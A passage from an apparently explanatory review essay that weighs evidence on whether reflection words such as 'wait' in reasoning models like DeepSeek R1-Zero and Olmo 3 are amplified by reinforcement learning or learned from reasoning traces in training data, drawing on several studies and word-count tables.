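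Tang and colleagues think the humanlike remarks come from internet forums and other informal human reasoning in the pretraining data, and that reinforcement learning can only build on what the base model already learned. When they sampled 1,024 solutions per problem, the chance that at least one was correct rose early in training and then levelled off. They interpret the early rise as a sign that training was activating reasoning patterns dormant in the base model. However, this measures only whether answers are correct. Finding out whether the base model already tended to write "wait" would require counting the word in its own responses.

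## The view that the words were already in the base model

Researchers can test a base model for reflection words with only a prompt and a set of problems, without training it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six models this way in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, and posted their results on 7 February 2025, within weeks of DeepSeek's preprint. They reported reflection at "epoch 0", before any reinforcement learning. If they are right, DeepSeek's "aha moment" need not mark the discovery of a new behavior, because reinforcement learning may amplify one that the base model already has.

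### Base models that reflect without training

A base model continues text, so it needs a prompt that makes an answer the likely continuation. For each model, Liu and colleagues tried DeepSeek's template for R1-Zero and another with an instruction to reason step by step, and kept the one that suited it better. Neither template includes an instruction to check the work. They took 500 questions from the MATH training set, spread evenly over five levels of difficulty, and sampled eight responses to each question at each of ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0, for a total of 40,000 responses per model. A higher temperature makes the model pick less likely tokens more often.

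The three Qwen2.5 models wrote "rethink", "recheck" and "try again". Microsoft's Rho-Math-7B also wrote "re-evaluate", and DeepSeek-Math-7B wrote "let's think again". Only Llama-3.1-8B produced no such phrase. Reflection was most common in the Qwen2.5 models and generally increased with temperature. Liu and colleagues concluded that every family they tested except Llama 3 reflects without further training.

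In an earlier blog post, Zeng, Huang and colleagues had reported an "aha moment" after a few steps of reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When Liu and colleagues gave the same example question to the base model, it also corrected itself.

They left "wait" off their list because base models sometimes drift into unrelated text, where the word may have nothing to do with checking. The post is therefore evidence about reflection in general, but it does not show how often these models write "wait".

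It also did not cover DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested that model on 500 MATH questions, using DeepSeek's template, in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (March 2025). In one response, it writes "Aha! I can use this" while working on a trigonometric sum. In another, about Pascal's triangle, it writes "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." In a third, it proposes to check the problem's conditions again.

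DeepSeek-V3-Base is a better test than the Qwen2.5 models because it behaves more like a model trained on ordinary text. When given a question without a template, it was the least likely of the tested models to answer rather than continue the text in some other way. The Qwen2.5 models answered every question without a template, and the mathematics versions scored best without one. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained the models on questions joined to answers. If so, some of the reflection in Qwen2.5 may come from material that resembles fine-tuning data.

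How often DeepSeek-V3-Base reflects is less clear. Liu and colleagues describe the amount only as "decent", and their chart shows how many of the 500 questions had at least one reflecting response out of eight. This measure makes a rare behaviour look common. If each response had an independent 1% chance of reflecting, about 39 questions would have at least one such response, and a 5% chance would raise that to about 168.

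Liu and colleagues counted a response as reflection only if it contained one of fifteen terms, such as "recheck" and "double-check", and GPT-4o-mini also judged it to be reflection. They combined the two checks because each made mistakes. The keyword search, for example, flagged a response that said to increase a number "and check again", which describes a search procedure. They left "wait" and "try again" off the list to avoid similar mistakes. None of the three printed passages from DeepSeek-V3-Base contains any of the fifteen terms, so the chart doesn't measure how often the model writes lines like those.

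The choice of terms also changed the result for Llama. In February, Liu and colleagues found no reflection phrases in Llama-3.1-8B, but in March they reported that Llama models frequently use "think again".

On the same questions, the finished R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model. Its responses were also about eight times as long, with correct ones averaging 4,965 characters, compared with 621 for the base model. If responses grew by a similar factor during DeepSeek's run, the ten reflection words became rarer relative to the amount of text.

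### Reflection words that did not increase

Reinforcement learning does not always make reflection words more common in a model that already uses them, although amplification implies that it should. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PPO on about 8,000 MATH questions and tracked "wait", "recheck", "alternatively", "retry" and "however". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52.0% to 77.4%, but the words did not become noticeably more frequent. "Recheck" appeared in the base model's responses before training, and training did not make it more common.

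This result supports the claim that reflection comes before reinforcement learning but not the claim that reinforcement learning amplifies it. Yeo and colleagues suggest that the model was too small, or that it had seen too many short worked solutions before reinforcement learning. They also measured at temperature zero, where the model always writes the most likely next token, and this may have hidden a change. If training had raised the probability of "wait" from 1% to 20% at some point in a solution, the model would still not have written it if another token was more likely.

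Yeo and colleagues then looked for the source of such phrases in web text. They had GPT-4o list typical ones, including "Wait, does that check out?" and "Let me verify that", and searched for similar passages in OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages often used in pretraining. Many of the matches came from discussion forums. In one thread, a student working out the volume of a slice of a cylinder writes "I think I am missing something" and starts again from the basics while another user gives hints.

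"Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs" raises the possibility that long reasoning traces descend from human dialogue such as forum discussions, and hypothesizes that reinforcement learning mainly recombines skills acquired in pretraining. The paper notes that OpenWebMath contains many forum threads, so its search for phrases there was likely to find some matches whatever their origin. None of the forum excerpts it prints contains "wait". The person who spots a mistake in a forum is often not the one who made it, so a model that learned from these threads would still have to apply the same scrutiny to its own text.

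### Correcting flawed reasoning during pretraining

If base models reflect, they must acquire the ability at some point in pretraining. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), by the company Essential AI, looks for that point in OLMo-2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. It tests 40 checkpoints from models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters on six sets of problems in mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge.

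For most of the problem sets, a stronger model introduced small errors into a correct solution, leading to a wrong answer. The experimenters added "Wait," to the end of the flawed solution and had each checkpoint continue from there. In 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and problem set, the checkpoint reached the right answer at least once. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of pretraining compute, with an average correlation of 0.76.

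Models corrected their own errors less often. For this test, Essential AI used wrong solutions that the checkpoint itself had written, keeping only questions that every checkpoint of that size had failed. Models made at least one correction in 154 of the 240 combinations (64%), but a combination counted even if the model succeeded on only one of dozens or hundreds of questions. The correlation between pretraining and accuracy was also weaker, ranging from 0.09 to 0.69 across the six sets. Models did become more likely to point out that something was wrong, even when they failed to fix it.

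"Wait" appears in these responses because the experimenters put it there, so the result concerns what a model does after the word. A further test on grade-school mathematics problems examined its effect. With nothing added to the flawed solution, models still recovered more often as pretraining progressed, mostly without mentioning an error. Adding "Wait, I made a mistake" improved accuracy greatly. The result for "Wait," alone fell between the two and closely followed this formula:

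accuracy with "Wait," = *e* × *M* + (1 − *e*) × *N*

Here *e* is the share of responses that acknowledge an error, *M* is the accuracy after "Wait, I made a mistake", and *N* is the accuracy of unacknowledged corrections when nothing is added. For example, if *e* is 40%, *M* is 70% and *N* is 20%, accuracy with "Wait," is 40%. *e* rose with more pretraining, so the partly trained model increasingly treated "Wait," as a cue that the preceding text contained a mistake.

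Essential AI also counts every correct answer as reflection, even if the response never mentions the error, so a model that ignored the flawed solution and solved the problem from scratch would count too. Correct answers that acknowledge the error are better evidence. Another language model identified these. In a comparison with human labels, at least 95% of the responses it flagged did contain reflection, but it missed between 24% and 39% of those that contained reflection.

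### How rare spontaneous reflection is

In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu and colleagues found that the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B, without such help, reflected in about 0.6% of its responses on MATH-500, or 3 in 500. In the example they print, the model writes "Reconsider" at the start of a numbered step and does not use "wait".

They then gave the base model the beginning of a solution by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model fine-tuned on DeepSeek's traces, cut off just before the fine-tuned model wrote "wait". When the base model continued the text, it now reflected in 18.6% of cases, compared with almost 100% for the fine-tuned model on its own.

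The inserted passages are in the style of a reasoning model and stop where that model began to reflect. Base models imitate the text they are given, so the 18.6% may partly result from imitation. But the base model could continue the passages with reflection only if it already associated such contexts with it. The experiment is therefore good evidence of a latent ability, although the 0.6% better indicates how much reflection the model's own responses would contain at the start of reinforcement learning.

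Zhu and colleagues also examined the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each token. They compared tokens just before "wait" with identical tokens that were not followed by reflection, such as full stops. In a middle layer, the hidden states of the two groups formed separate clusters in both the base model and the fine-tuned one. Adding the average difference between the groups to the hidden states made both models reflect more, and subtracting it made them reflect less. The base model therefore has an internal signal connected with reflection, though the signal may represent something simpler, such as the previous step looking wrong.

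### Why a Qwen model improved more than a Llama model

All of these tests check existing models for reflection. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) changed the starting model and observed the effect on reinforcement learning. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

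Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B both started with low scores. After 250 steps of the same training, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%. Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to count four behaviours in the responses: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining, which means working back from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama.

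Gandhi and colleagues tested whether this explained the gap by fine-tuning Llama on 1,000 Countdown solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that displayed chosen behaviours, a step they call priming. When the examples included backtracking, Llama's later gains from reinforcement learning matched or exceeded Qwen's. Examples with the right behaviours but wrong answers worked as well. Examples with empty reasoning, or with placeholder text of the same length, left Llama at about 30% to 35% accuracy, so longer responses alone did not help.

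When the priming examples contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more common and subgoal setting and backward chaining less common. But Gandhi and colleagues found that each of the last two survived training when the examples combined it only with backtracking, so which behaviours training keeps depends on which others are available.

Pretraining data could produce the same effect as priming. In a sample of 200,000 documents from OpenWebMath and another mathematical collection, backtracking and verification were infrequent. Gandhi and colleagues selected documents rich in the four behaviours, had a Qwen model rewrite them as questions with worked reasoning, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. After reinforcement learning, this Llama performed about as well as Qwen. A Llama model trained on the same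 amount of text with few of the behaviours improved little.

These experiments are the best evidence that the starting model matters, because they change its behaviour and hold the reinforcement learning fixed. Gandhi and colleagues explain the result by saying that reinforcement learning "can only amplify behaviors that appear in successful trajectories". This claim is stronger than the experiment can show. If each step used 256 problems with four responses each, as their settings suggest, unprimed Llama learned from about 256,000 responses, a twentieth of R1-Zero's total. A longer run might have produced behaviours that this one didn't.

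The experiments also concern behaviours and scores, not reflection words. The example of verification quoted from Qwen, "8\*35 is 280 which is too high", contains no reflection word. Later in training, Qwen stopped writing such comments and tried one combination after another until it found the answer.

### Selecting a behaviour and inventing one

According to the argument for amplification, base models already reflect to some degree. Reinforcement learning works on responses that the model itself produces and makes the successful ones more likely. On this view, reflection words become more common because training selects an existing behaviour rather than creating a new one.

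Experiments with fully known training data support the general idea. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models from scratch on mixtures of mathematics data in which each set of worked solutions had a recognizable format. When they then applied reinforcement learning, the models quickly converged on one format and largely stopped using the others. This was usually, but not always, the format in which the model was most accurate. One model began with 62% of its solutions in one code format and 28% in another, and ended up using the rarer one. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the more common format in pretraining, the model converged on that format instead, even though it was less accurate. With the same training data, a model with a billion parameters shifted toward solutions in ordinary language, while a smaller one shifted toward code. Reinforcement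 learning also made solutions more uniform within the chosen format, down to the type of quotation marks. The study examined formats rather than reflection words, but it shows that reinforcement learning can make one pretrained style dominate without any new examples of it.

There is less evidence that base models already write "wait" than that they already reflect in general. Liu and colleagues excluded the word from their counts, and Essential AI supplied it in the prompt. Kou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 base models, the source of much of the evidence for reflection, almost never write it. The clearest example is the line about overthinking from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which at least shows that R1-Zero's base model could produce the word unprompted.

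Even where a word is present, its presence does not explain a several-fold rise. A simplified model of training makes this clear. Suppose that a share *p* of responses contains a reflection word, and that these responses are correct with probability *s*₁ and the others with probability *s*₀. Each training step then changes the log-odds of the word, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), by an amount proportional to

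*p*(1 − *p*)(*s*₁ − *s*₀).

If *p* is zero, nothing happens, which is the amplification view's main point. But nothing happens either if *s*₁ equals *s*₀, however common the word is. Tests on base models measure *p*. A rise also requires that responses with the word succeed more often than those without it, and these tests do not establish that. (*s*₁ may exceed *s*₀ without the reflection itself helping, and *First Try Matters* (2025) finds that accuracy gains from reinforcement learning come mainly from better first answers.)

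*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) counts reflective phrases per 1,000 tokens during reinforcement learning with three methods of scoring a model's reasoning. The rate rose steadily with one method and hardly at all with the other two. Accuracy collapsed early in those two runs, so this compares one successful run with two failures. Still, the difference came from how the training rewarded responses.

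The simplified model also shows that selection alone can produce a long flat stretch followed by a sudden rise, so such a rise is poor evidence of invention. Training has few examples of a rare word to reinforce, so the word spreads slowly at first and then quickly. A word that starts in 0.6% of responses takes about seven times as long to reach half of them as one that starts in 5%, and spends about 86% of that time below 5%. Its frequency would look flat for most of the run and then rise sharply, much like that of "wait" in R1-Zero. Real training is more complicated, since each change to the weights affects many words at once.

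Whether the result counts as learned depends partly on how "learned" is defined. A language model gives every token some probability, so any base model can write "wait". A more useful test is whether the behaviour appears in the responses sampled during training often enough for the reward to reinforce it. A behaviour found in 0.6% of responses meets that test, since a step with 512 responses would contain about three examples.

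A base model may be capable of several behaviours separately but almost never combine them. Suppose that solving a hard problem requires a model to catch four mistakes, and that the base model catches each one independently with a probability of 5%. It would catch all four about once in 160,000 attempts. If training raises each probability to 80%, the model will catch all four 41% of the time. That improvement counts as learning, even if the base model could already make each correction.

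*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) argues formally that reinforcement learning teaches something that imitation does not. It treats reasoning as two tasks performed with the same weights: producing a candidate answer, and deciding whether to stop or try again. In this framework, rewards for results train both tasks effectively, but the fine-tuning objective trains them unevenly, which the paper gives as the reason fine-tuned models lack genuine self-reflection. If the paper is correct, a base model could already have the words for trying again and still need reinforcement learning to decide when to do so.

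Liu and colleagues allow for a similar change. They ran reinforcement learning on Countdown with Qwen2.5-3B, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong one in the right format. Until step 88, the model mainly learned to finish its answers and format them properly, and its responses became shorter. It then began to earn the larger reward by retrying more often, and its responses became longer. The base model had already made such retries, but many were what Liu and colleagues call superficial, meaning they did not lead to a better solution. In their account, reinforcement learning turns this superficial reflection into effective reflection, so it improves the habit as well as making it more frequent. This is close to what DeepSeek meant when it wrote that training unlocks a base model's potential.

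## The view that the word comes from training data

Most of the evidence from base models concerns reflection in general, so it does not show where the word "wait" comes from. In October 2026, Kou and colleagues concluded that the word usually comes from reasoning traces in the training data and that reinforcement learning rarely introduces it.

### Counting the word without judging the behaviour

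Kou and colleagues counted "wait" in the output of 120 released or final models and at 96 checkpoints along training runs. They gave the models MATH-500 problems, sampled two to eight responses to each, and used the prompt template and temperature that suited each model. Counting a word doesn't require judging whether the model is reflecting, so the results, unlike those of Zeng and colleagues, don't depend on another model's labels. But the counts can't show whether a model checks its work.

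Kou and colleagues count a zero-RL run as having introduced "wait" only if the base model uses the word fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens, the final model uses it at least that often, and the two confidence intervals do not overlap. They set this rule before evaluating the released zero-RL models.

They later added another rule, when some models scored far below their published accuracy. It excludes a released run if their own evaluation reached less than half the published score, or if at least 20% of responses hit the length limit. This removed runs from Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, and DAPO was excluded because its developers had published no MATH-500 score. The rule makes little difference to the result, since 17 of the 18 remaining runs stay without the word, compared with 22 of 23 when the excluded runs are counted.

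A base model just below the threshold could still write "wait" once in every 40 responses of 500 tokens, so a training step with 512 responses would contain about a dozen instances. But most of the base models in the study were far below that level. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, never wrote the word in about 424,000 tokens.

### Higher accuracy without "wait"

A large gain in mathematics doesn't require the word "wait", which stayed nearly absent in the 17 runs while accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B went from 10.8% to 91.4% with 4 instances of the word in 2.4 million tokens. Kou and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math models themselves with GRPO. The 7-billion-parameter model rose from 16.9% to 76.0%, and two runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached about 74%. None of the three final checkpoints produced "wait".

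Some of Open-Reasoner-Zero's 80-point improvement from reinforcement learning came from learning to answer under an unfamiliar template. Before that training, its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored between 10.8% and 50.4%, depending on the template and settings.

The 18 runs also have little variety in their starting models. Fourteen started from Qwen2.5 models, three from Qwen3 and one from Mistral-Small-24B, so the result is well established for Qwen2.5 and much less so for other models. In the Mistral run, the search found 7 matches in 1.5 million tokens. The few genuine matches were "But wait!", written after the final answer, and the rest were in garbled text.

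Reinforcement learning may have taught these models the same habit in different words. To check, Kou and colleagues looked at which reflection words opened sentences in their own Qwen2.5-Math runs. At the last checkpoints, "however" made up 99.6% of these words in one run and 100% in the other two, while "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" were essentially absent. "However" often signals no reflection, but it is on DeepSeek's list of ten words, so the total count for that list could rise during a run without any increase in "wait".

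The finding about "wait" doesn't extend to every reflection word. "Rethink", "recheck" and "recalculate" became more common in the single-problem experiment by Wang, Yang and colleagues, which produced one of the 17 models.

Kou and colleagues also stopped their runs too early to rule out a late rise in "wait". Their runs ended at step 400, but in R1-Zero the word was nearly absent until about step 4,000. An R1-Zero checkpoint from step 400 would probably have looked just like theirs.

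### Learning the word from traces

By contrast, 13 of the 14 models that started from bases without "wait" and were fine-tuned on reasoning traces began producing the word. The median rate for the group was 3.54 per 1,000 tokens. Some of these models later went through reinforcement learning, but others, such as OpenThinker-7B at 4.05, had only the fine-tuning.

The cleanest comparison uses models that all started from Qwen2.5-32B:

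| Model | Training after the base model | MATH-500 accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Zero-RL | 83.8% | 0 |
| DAPO | Zero-RL | 76.4% | Under 0.01 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Zero-RL | 91.4% | Under 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on DeepSeek's traces | 89.5% | 3.25 |
| QwQ-32B | Initial fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 89.6% | 4.42 |

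The five models share their pretraining, so the difference must come from later training. Accuracy doesn't explain it, since Open-Reasoner-Zero scored slightly higher than either model that writes "wait". QwQ-32B is weaker evidence than the DeepSeek model because its developers have not released the data for its initial fine-tuning.

The fourteenth model, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, was fine-tuned on traces from a later version of R1. It mostly opens sentences with "but" and "perhaps", and writes "wait" only 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens. Kou and colleagues take this as a sign that a fine-tuned model adopts whichever opening words its traces contain. Counting those words in the traces would test this idea. The model is an exception only because the tally of 13 uses a threshold of 0.5 per 1,000 tokens. It would be included under the 0.05 threshold used for zero-RL runs.

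In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on only 920 of R1's solutions, one for each AIME problem from 1983 to 2023, without removing the wrong ones. After 295 steps, the model scored 61.2% on AIME 2024. Three zero-RL models trained from the same base, DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo, scored between 27.3% and 50.6%.

The fine-tuned model often wrote "wait", "hmm" and "maybe", in a pattern close to R1's. DAPO and the base model almost never wrote these words. Hu, Lu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning adjusts words the base model already uses but has little effect on those it rarely uses.

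Response length can't explain the contrast. On AIME 2024, the fine-tuned model's responses averaged about 14,000 tokens, less than twice DAPO's average of about 7,900. Hu, Lu and colleagues also counted ordinary mathematical vocabulary, such as "assume", "simplify" and "substitute", and found similar amounts in both models. DeepSeek's word count didn't include a neutral comparison of this kind.

To test whether the fine-tuned model had learned only the words, they then blocked it from writing sixteen of them, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "but". Its score fell from 61.2% to 50.3% on AIME 2024, but only from 93.8% to 91.7% on the easier MATH-500. On AIME 2024, GPT-4o's count of signs that the model was monitoring its own reasoning fell from 7.6 to 4.6 per response. In one example, the model switched to Chinese and wrote the equivalent of "but wait a moment".

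Some of the lost accuracy may come from having to write without everyday words such as "but" and "me". The model still reconsidered its steps without the words it usually used to signal this. It had learned this behavior from the traces along with the vocabulary, and a word count does not detect the behavior.

### The word's arrival in Olmo 3

Comparisons between finished models show which kind of training goes with the word. Olmo 3 also shows when the word arrived, because its developers released checkpoints from each stage before reinforcement learning. Kou and colleagues found the following rates for the 7-billion-parameter model:

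| Point in training | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 0.04 | 0.1% |
| End of mid-training | 4.03 | 35.7% |
| Finished base model | 4.94 | 51.2% |

The rate had been just as low at earlier points in pretraining, then rose about a hundredfold during mid-training. After mid-training, the word opened a sentence in 88.6% of instances, as it typically does in reasoning traces. The rate rose further, to 4.94, during the stage that extends the length of text the model can handle. According to Ettinger and colleagues, about two thirds of the data for that stage came from the mid-training mixture, so the model probably saw more of the same traces.

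At the end of pretraining, the model could solve almost nothing, so it may have lacked "wait" partly because it wasn't yet writing proper solutions. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5's base models solve many of the same problems and hardly ever write the word.

Ettinger and colleagues list nine sources for the 8.3 billion tokens of reasoning traces in the mid-training mixture. The two largest are a set labelled as QwQ traces and a general reasoning mix, at about 1.9 billion tokens each. Llama Nemotron and OpenThoughts2 traces contribute 1.25 billion each, and Gemini traces about 0.25 billion. Another 0.85 billion tokens are existing mathematical solutions that GPT-4.1 tidied up while keeping all the original reasoning.

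The developers created the remaining billion tokens with GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Most of these tokens come from exercises aimed at seven abilities, including self-awareness, evaluation and backtracking. Ettinger and colleagues chose these abilities partly because Gandhi and colleagues had linked such behaviours in a base model to better results from reinforcement learning.

These sources could easily supply the word. If the QwQ traces contain "wait" as often as QwQ-32B's answers to MATH-500, they alone would include about 8 million instances. This estimate is rough because the traces may cover other subjects and may come from another version of the model.

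But the rest of the mixture also differed from the pretraining data. It included conversations about mathematical solutions, web pages rewritten by Qwen3, and questions based on Reddit threads. Kou and colleagues identify the stage of training when the word appeared but don't link it to particular documents, so their counts alone don't show that it came from the traces.

OLMo 2, the previous generation, is a useful comparison because its developers also added a mid-training stage. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the mixture as carefully filtered web pages plus specialised data, much of it synthetic. For the mathematics portion, *OLMo-Detect* (2026) names GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct among the models that wrote the synthetic text, and neither is a reasoning model. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model writes "wait" only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens, and the versions that went through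 fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning essentially never write it.

Olmo 3's developers reused all of that mathematics portion except text that overlapped with benchmarks. It makes up 10.7 billion of the 100 billion tokens, more than the reasoning traces do. OLMo 2 rarely writes the word, so the mathematics portion is an unlikely source of it. The traces are the most plausible remaining source.

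A more direct test may need little new training. Ettinger and colleagues have already compared two models, one trained with the reasoning traces and instruction data and one trained without either. Counting "wait" in both models' output would show whether the word depends on that data. The instruction data could still be the cause, but that is less likely than the traces because OLMo 2's mixture also contained instruction data.

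Only some uses of "wait" after mid-training are reflective, meaning that they introduce a second look. Kou and colleagues had ten annotators with doctoral-level training agree on labels for a small sample of sentences. The annotators, who did not know which checkpoint each sentence came from, judged 15 of 27 uses from the mid-training checkpoint to be reflective, compared with 2 of 27 from pretraining. The team had decided in advance to call the mid-training uses reflective only if at least 75% qualified, so it reports only that the word became more common. But if about half of the uses are reflective, the model writes a reflective "wait" about twice per 1,000 tokens, still far more often than before mid-training.

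### Changing the mid-training data on purpose

The evidence from Olmo 3 is observational, since nobody repeated its training while changing only the traces. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments on a related question. They changed a Llama model's mid-training data and observed how it then responded to reinforcement learning.

Without extra mid-training, Llama-3.2-3B responded badly to reinforcement learning. It typically answered straight away and then repeated itself until it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. Wang, Zhou and colleagues continued its training on 20 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, with or without a 10% share of worked solutions. After reinforcement learning, models trained with short solutions did no better than those trained on web pages alone. Long reasoning traces greatly improved accuracy but made reinforcement learning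 unstable, with sudden jumps in response length and drops in performance. A different prompt template and a length limit that rose in stages from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens made it steadier.

In a larger version, the Llama model trained on 200 billion tokens of mostly web text, then on 20 billion more, 30% of which were long traces. After reinforcement learning, it performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B.

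These experiments show that traces in mid-training can change what reinforcement learning does to a model. The comparison between long and short solutions isn't perfectly controlled, because the models with long traces had a limit of 8,192 tokens from the start and the others 4,096. More importantly, the experiments measure accuracy and response length but not how often the models use "wait". They make it more plausible that mid-training can instill a style of reasoning, but the evidence that "wait" is part of that style comes from Kou and colleagues. Counting the word before and after reinforcement learning in Llama models mid-trained on short and long solutions would connect the two findings.

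### Other base models that already write "wait"

Olmo 3 is not unusual among recent base models. Kou and colleagues measured 4.95 instances per 1,000 tokens in MiMo-7B, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, and 4.18 in SmolLM3-3B, an open model released through Hugging Face. Both rates are about as high as those of finished reasoning models, and both models' developers report including reasoning data before the base model was complete.

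The four Qwen3.5 base models also write "wait", at rates from 0.93 for the largest (9 billion parameters) to 1.96 for the smallest (0.8 billion). They are weaker evidence for the training-data view because Kou and colleagues do not describe what the models trained on. It would be circular to infer that the data contained traces from the fact that the models write "wait".

Frequent use of "wait" by a model built on any of these base models is therefore not evidence that reinforcement learning introduced the word. Reinforcement learning can still greatly change how often the word appears. The word became much more frequent in the released Olmo 3 zero-RL run, but in another experiment reinforcement learning removed a "wait" that researchers had added through fine-tuning.

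### The run in which the word did appear

The one counterexample among the 18 runs is General-Reasoner, a zero-RL model trained from Qwen3-4B-Base. The base model wrote "wait" once in about 434,000 tokens. After reinforcement learning the rate was 0.29 per 1,000 tokens, more than a hundred times as high. Most instances opened a sentence in which the model corrected itself, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." When Kou and colleagues repeated the sampling with other settings and random seeds, the rate was between 0.14 and 0.37, so the word's appearance was not limited to one sample.

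They conjecture that the habit was latent in the base model. Qwen3's developers describe a pretraining stage with more science, code, reasoning and synthetic data, but it is unclear whether that data included reasoning traces.

The other Qwen3 runs give the conjecture some support. A run using the same recipe on Qwen3-14B-Base ended at 0.04, and a GRPO run by Kou and colleagues from the 4-billion-parameter base briefly reached 0.08 before falling back to 0.03. Every other counted run, from Qwen2.5 or Mistral, ended below 0.01. The three runs that started from Qwen3 therefore had the highest final rates among the 18, which suggests that something about those base models matters. The recipe matters too, because two recipes gave quite different results from the same 4-billion-parameter base.

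The claim that "wait" is "latent" in Qwen3's base models is hard to disprove, because any base model can in principle write the word. Researchers could test it only by inspecting Qwen3's training data or by checking whether the base models give "wait" an unusually high probability at points where a solution has gone wrong.

The result for General-Reasoner also depends on the threshold. Under the 0.05 rule, the base model counts as not using the word, so reinforcement learning counts as having introduced it. But the base model did write it once, and reinforcement learning may have amplified that rare habit, as Liu and colleagues would expect. General-Reasoner's rate is still less than a tenth of the median for models fine-tuned on traces.

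### Why R1-Zero remains unexplained

Kou and colleagues did not trace R1-Zero, the model that started the debate. The reinforcement learning runs they traced used models with at most 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of R1-Zero's size. Larger models may behave differently, and Tang and colleagues' trillion-parameter Ring-Zero wrote "wait" in some of its printed examples.

Hu, Lu and colleagues note that R1-Zero's responses contain the reflection words that their smaller zero-RL models lack, and they suggest two possible reasons, neither of which they tested. DeepSeek-V3-Base may already have reflected often enough for reinforcement learning to build on, as the tests by Liu and colleagues indicate. DeepSeek may also have had better prompts and training settings, which let a more capable model benefit from reflection before its output became too uniform to change.

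If the word comes from training data, its likely source differs between models. Olmo 3 and the fine-tuned models probably learned it from text by earlier reasoning models. R1-Zero more likely learned it from human writing, because the data for its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, apparently predates those models.

Several of the models that learned "wait" from traces learned it from R1 or its successors. Training data can therefore explain how the word spread between models, but not how it first became common in R1-Zero.

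Researchers with enough computing power could still test part of this by applying the same count to DeepSeek-V3-Base and the finished R1-Zero. If the base model wrote "wait" much more often than Qwen2.5 did, that would suggest that training amplified a habit R1-Zero already had from its base model. If the base model almost never wrote it, R1-Zero would be a second and much larger exception alongside General-Reasoner.

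## Where the counts disagree and why

Researchers who tested the same models disagree about whether reflection words appear and whether they become more common during reinforcement learning. For example, Liu and colleagues report that Qwen2.5's base models reflect readily without further training, but Kou and colleagues found that they almost never write "wait". Most of these disagreements come from differences in which words each team counted, how it sampled the text, and how it treated unfinished responses.

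### Different words and different units

Liu and colleagues counted how many of 500 questions got at least one reflecting response in eight attempts, and they left "wait" off their lists of reflection words. Kou and colleagues measured only the rate of "wait".

The difference in units alone could produce the disagreement. Suppose a base model writes "recheck" once in 2% of its responses, which average 500 tokens. About 75 of the 500 questions would then have at least one response with the word, but its rate would be only 0.04 per 1,000 tokens, which Kou and colleagues would classify as nearly absent. Both findings about Qwen2.5 can therefore be correct.

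The single-problem experiment shows the effect of the word list more directly, because "recheck" and similar words rose while "wait" stayed nearly absent. A faulty evaluation is an unlikely explanation, because Wang and colleagues measured a gain of 37.6 points on MATH-500 and Kou and colleagues measured a similar gain of 39.8.

Kou and colleagues also applied earlier studies' word lists to two Olmo 3 runs. The table gives the counts at the start and end of reinforcement learning.

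| Count | Zero-RL run | Olmo 3 Think |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's ten words, per 1,000 tokens | 13.7 to 25.8 | 11.4 to 11.6 |
| "Wait" alone, per 1,000 tokens | 4.9 to 12.4 | 3.9 to 4.5 |
| Zeng and colleagues' seven keywords | 15.1 to 84.0 | 24.7 to 32.4 |

Depending on the count, the same Olmo 3 Think text shows no change, a small rise or a rise of almost a third. In the zero-RL run, the increase ranges from about 2-fold to more than 5-fold. Kou and colleagues describe the last row as a rate per 1,000 tokens too, but this is hard to believe. That row's word list shares "wait", "however" and "retry" with DeepSeek's, so its other four terms would have to occur almost 60 times per 1,000 tokens by the end of the zero-RL run. The figures look more like counts per response.

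Studies also stop at different points in training. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 8,000 MATH questions and found that the total number of reflection keywords did not follow response length. In the single-problem experiment, which started from the same base model, keyword count and response length rose together, but mainly after step 1,250. Liu and colleagues' post covers the equivalent of only 48 steps of the recipe they were following, so their run could have shown the same pattern later.

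### When a quotation seems to contradict a rate

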